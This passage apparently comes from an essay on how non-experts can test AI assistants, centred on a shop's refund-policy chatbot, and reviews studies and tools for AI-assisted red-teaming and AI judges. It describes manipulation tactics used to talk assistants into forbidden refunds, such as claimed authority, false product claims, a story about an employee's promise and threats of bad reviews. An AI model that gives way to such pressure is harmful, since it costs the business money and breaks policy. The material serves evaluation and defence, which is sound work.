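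With the AI's help, the average share of a student's messages that caused a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 caused no failures either way. The average student also tried more strategies (3.3 instead of 2.5), such as claiming professional authority or slipping a false claim about a product into a question. But as a group, the students had already tried every strategy on the researchers' list without help, so the AI mainly gave each student ideas that other students already had. That is still valuable to a shop owner, who usually tests alone.

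The suggestions also narrowed some students' thinking. Students could write their own messages, but 33 of the 71 sent only AI-generated ones. One student found the suggestions helpful as a starting point, but less so when they already had a clear idea. Students also often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change, so it is unclear how much they judged for themselves. The helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, which may share blind spots.

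The students all came from one course, and some studied computer science or AI. They were closer to ordinary users than CheckList's participants were, but a shop owner may need more help than a 12-minute session and a short demonstration.

### Machine-written cases and verdicts

Finding more failures is useful only if the test cases make sense. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) compared test items that GPT-4 had helped to write with items from people. The items test whether a model can follow what a character believes. In one item, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in another, and the model has to say which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher.

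The researchers designed the structure of these stories, and GPT-4 filled in the characters, places and events. A program combined the pieces into 5,000 items. People rated 200 of these, along with 50 items from a large crowdsourced benchmark and 50 written by researchers. The GPT-4 items scored higher than the crowdsourced ones, especially for coherence and clarity, and about as high as those written by researchers. About 3% of the generated items contained common-sense errors.

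This is good evidence that a model can write clear cases once a person has designed the test. But the ratings concerned individual stories, not whether the collection covered what matters, so they are not evidence that a model can decide what to test. For example, the classroom scenes written for the school social workers were mostly realistic but left out "brainstate".

Research on a related task suggests that AI help can also make up for a lack of training. In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025), design experts and laypeople wrote short stories about how someone would use a piece of software. Laypeople wrote 14 of the 25 best-rated stories and used an AI assistant for 12 of those 14. The study can't show how good those 12 would have been without the assistant.

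AI feedback may improve the criteria people write as well as their test cases. In an experiment in *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 36 people created grading rubrics for written work. The paper's tool checked each draft against a rubric for good rubrics and suggested changes. People who used it produced better rubrics than those with simpler tools, according to an AI judge. The judge's scores agreed well with those of two human experts, but some of the gain may still reflect biases shared by the AI that gave the advice and the AI judge.

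Judging test results is harder to delegate. *AdaT²* (2026) describes software that writes tests for conversational assistants and uses an AI auditor to check them. A human expert and three AI models from separate families reviewed 37 test results for an airline assistant, including all seven that the software had reported as failures. All three models agreed with the expert on 35 of the 37. The other two were among the seven reported failures. All three models wrongly accepted both as real, while the expert rejected one and found the other inconclusive.

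Overall agreement of 95% can therefore hide a much higher error rate among the failures, which are the results an owner would act on. With seven failures and one expert, the true error rate is very uncertain. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat agreement between several AI judges as confirmation.

### Software available now

Newer tools are meant to make testing easier, but there is much less evidence on whether they do. For LLARS, an open-source platform from Nuremberg, there are at least reports from people who aren't AI specialists. *LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler et al., 2026) describes how online counselors and developers use the platform to write instructions for a model together, generate replies in bulk and grade them. The graders can't see which model or instructions produced a reply, and the platform calculates how closely human and AI graders agree.

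Six counseling experts and three developers said in interviews that LLARS was intuitive and saved time. The interviews are evidence that people like working with it, but not that their tests became more valid. The current version handles single replies rather than whole conversations, and a feature to detect systematic bias in AI graders is only planned.

YourBench, from Hugging Face, writes test questions from documents that the user provides. McConnon reports in *AI's new benchmark rule* that YourBench recreated seven parts of MMLU, the general knowledge exam, for under $15, and that the new version ranked models in the same order as the original. Marina Danilevsky of IBM cautions in the same article that success on MMLU doesn't mean the method works on all material. The obvious document for the shop to provide is its refund policy, but the resulting questions would probably test whether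 the assistant knows the policy, not whether it applies it.

Other tools leave more of the test design to a conversation between the user and an AI agent. With smevals, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) announced in July, the user has a coding agent learn the tool and build a test, which then runs on several models. Smevals stores replies separately from grades, so a user who finds a flaw in the criterion can correct it and regrade the same replies. It can also publish the results as a web page. Willison mentions no trial with users in the announcement, and the tool is easiest for people used to typing commands.

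Codefi's *MyBench* starts with a 45-minute interview about the user's work, from which an AI agent writes three to five tests with realistic files and hidden traps. Its project page reports no evaluation with users, and its scoring has a weakness. An AI judge lists pieces of evidence for and against an answer, each worth between one and five points, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 100:

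score = 50 + 8 × (total points / √number of items).

The formula also pulls scores toward 50 when there are fewer than 20 items. An answer scores 86 if the judge finds 20 good points worth one each, and a longer answer with 40 such points scores the maximum of 100. The square root limits the reward for length but doesn't remove it. MyBench also reports a "confidence" figure, which reaches 100% at 20 items. This figure measures how much the judge wrote about an answer, not whether another task or another run would give a similar score.

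The media company Every (2026) is building a personal benchmark for each employee and has published a workflow for turning the corrections people already give AI into checks. These corrections are a sensible source of criteria because they come from real work, but they cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The evidence so far is the experience of Every's head of evaluations, who concluded from his own benchmark that a smaller model could do much of his daily work.

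Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, which are meant for AI researchers, automate more of the process. Petri has an AI agent hold long conversations with a model, based on scenarios the researcher describes in plain language. Bloom takes a description of one behavior, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often the behavior appears. The measured rates apply only to those scenarios.

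### What a trustworthy tool would do

No existing tool has been shown to prevent all the common mistakes. The table lists what such a tool would need to do and, for each requirement, a failure that justifies it.

| What the tool should do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Establish the claim before any testing | People took one success as proof that an instruction worked |
| Propose missing situations | Educators tried only 26% of the kinds of adversarial request that users later made |
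| Add cases where the opposite behavior is right | An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks |
| Repeat and reword messages automatically | The first answer to the car-wash question was a poor guide to the next ten for 16 of 53 models |
| Show an interval with every rate | Ten clean passes can look like proof, but allow a failure rate of up to 26% |
| Compare the AI judge's marks with the user's | Three AI models accepted the same two doubtful failures |
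| Record the product, version and date | One model's behavior reversed within two months |
| Save everything another person needs to rerun the test | Researchers struggled to repeat published audits of TikTok |

The four e-commerce evaluators who reviewed the students' results in Park and colleagues' study had similar requests. They wanted to see what the students had and hadn't tested, and whether a successful attack would still work after a fix. They also wanted evidence of how well the AI helpers performed.

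### The refund test from start to finish

Suppose the shop owner has a tool with all these features. It first has the owner write down the claim the test should support. "It follows our refund policy" is too broad, so the owner instead claims that the assistant promises a refund in fewer than one in ten requests for refunds that the policy forbids. With 20 such requests a month and an average refund of $40, that would cost less than $80 a month, which the owner can accept. The tool calculates that 29 messages are enough if the assistant passes them all, or 46 if it fails one. The owner chooses 46 in advance, so that the assistant can make one mistake and still pass.

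The tool then checks the policy for gaps. The owner decides that the 30 days start on delivery, that day 30 counts, and that a bank statement is not a receipt. A reply fails if it would lead a reasonable customer to expect money that the policy doesn't allow, so "I'm sure we can sort something out" fails. To check that this rule captures what matters, the owner grades 20 practice replies and then compares those grades with the AI judge's. Szymanski and colleagues describe a similar comparison with teaching specialists, but they found that the AI judge's scores were sometimes inconsistent and hard to understand without a justification.

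To measure the rate, the tool draws 46 forbidden requests at random from the last three months of real messages, and another 46 requests from customers who were owed a refund. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* likewise advises adding real cases to synthetic ones, since a judge tuned only on artificial failures may miss the messier failures that users encounter.

Finding weaknesses requires a separate set of cases. The owner writes down every way a customer might talk the assistant into a refund, and only then looks at the tool's suggestions, which include a gift without a receipt and a customer who threatens a bad review. The owner removes any that would never happen in the shop and keeps 12.

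Each situation has a second version in which one changed fact makes the refund due, such as a purchase 12 days ago instead of 45. The assistant passes only if it gets both versions right. Gandhi and colleagues scored their stories about beliefs this way. In one of the hardest conditions, GPT-4 was right 62% of the time when the character knew about the change and 77% when the character didn't, but it got both versions right only 40% of the time.

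The tool writes each of the 24 messages in three wordings and sends each wording five times in new conversations, for 360 replies. It sends the 92 real messages once each, because repeats would reveal little about other customers. It sends all messages through the chat window that customers use.

The owner grades the 92 replies to real customers without seeing the AI judge's marks. The judge grades the other 360. The owner then reads every reply the judge failed and a random 50 that it passed. If all 50 deserved to pass, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the replies the judge passed should have failed.

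Suppose the results are as follows.

| Messages | Result | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 46 forbidden requests from real customers | 1 promised refund | The assistant fails on less than 10% of such requests |
| 46 deserving requests from real customers | 3 refusals | It wrongly refuses between 2% and 18% of such requests |
| 12 pairs written to cause failures | It believed the story about an employee's promise in 3 of 15 replies | It can be talked into a forbidden refund |

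The owner's original claim barely holds. The test also exposed a possible problem with deserving customers, which testing only forbidden requests would have missed. The three failures in the last row don't count toward either rate. The real messages were all customers' opening messages, so the rates don't cover what happens after a long argument.

The tool saves the messages, replies, criterion, product version and date in a file that the manager can rerun. The owner sends the supplier the replies about the employee's promise but keeps several other pairs private. When the supplier announces a fix, the tests with deserving customers will matter as much as those with forbidden requests, because fixes often overcorrect. After Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a program that had classified neutral statements about immigration as negative, it classified openly critical statements as neutral. Similarly,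 an assistant that has learned to discount stories about employees might start refusing customers who mention an employee for an innocent reason.

### Whose question the test answers

An AI tool that writes the test cases, grades the replies and summarizes the results may replace the user's question with one that is easier to test. Suppose the owner of an AI assistant types "check that it follows our refund policy" and leaves the rest to the tool. The tool writes a quiz about the policy, because that is the easiest test to generate and grade. The assistant scores 98%, and the owner concludes that it won't promise refunds the policy forbids, even though the quiz didn't test that.

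The trials give this worry some support. Nearly half of the students in Park and colleagues' study relied entirely on suggested messages, and many accepted the AI's verdicts. People may notice an absurd case in a list, but they are less likely to notice that a needed case is missing.

Gandhi and colleagues considered a narrower version of the problem, that a model might do well on a test because it helped write it. They argue that describing a situation and drawing the right inference from it are different abilities, and point out that GPT-4 made mistakes on its own stories. They also had another company's model, Claude 2, write a second set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. These points address the problem well for questions whose correct answers follow from a fixed structure, but not for a criterion like "friendly enough", where the AI's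 idea of a good reply may differ from the owner's.

A better argument for these tools is that people working alone also write narrower tests than they intend. CheckList's unaided participants covered fewer than half as many abilities as those with the list, despite their training. The educators who built tutoring chatbots mostly tested cooperative students. An AI's suggestions may be biased, but they can still include an angry customer whom a polite owner would not have thought of.

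The risk is therefore greatest when the AI chooses the claim, the criterion or the final verdict, and smallest when it adds cases to a test that a person has already defined. The AI has less chance to redirect the test if the owner writes the claim, the criterion and the first cases before seeing its suggestions. Writing these first is a reasonable precaution, but none of these trials compared it with letting the AI go first.

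The trials also measured the wrong outcomes to settle this question. They counted failures or strategies, or assessed the quality of what people wrote, but did not check whether people reached the right conclusion about the system. A better trial would give non-experts an assistant whose failure rate the researchers already knew, let half of them use a tool, and ask everyone whether they would trust the assistant with their customers.
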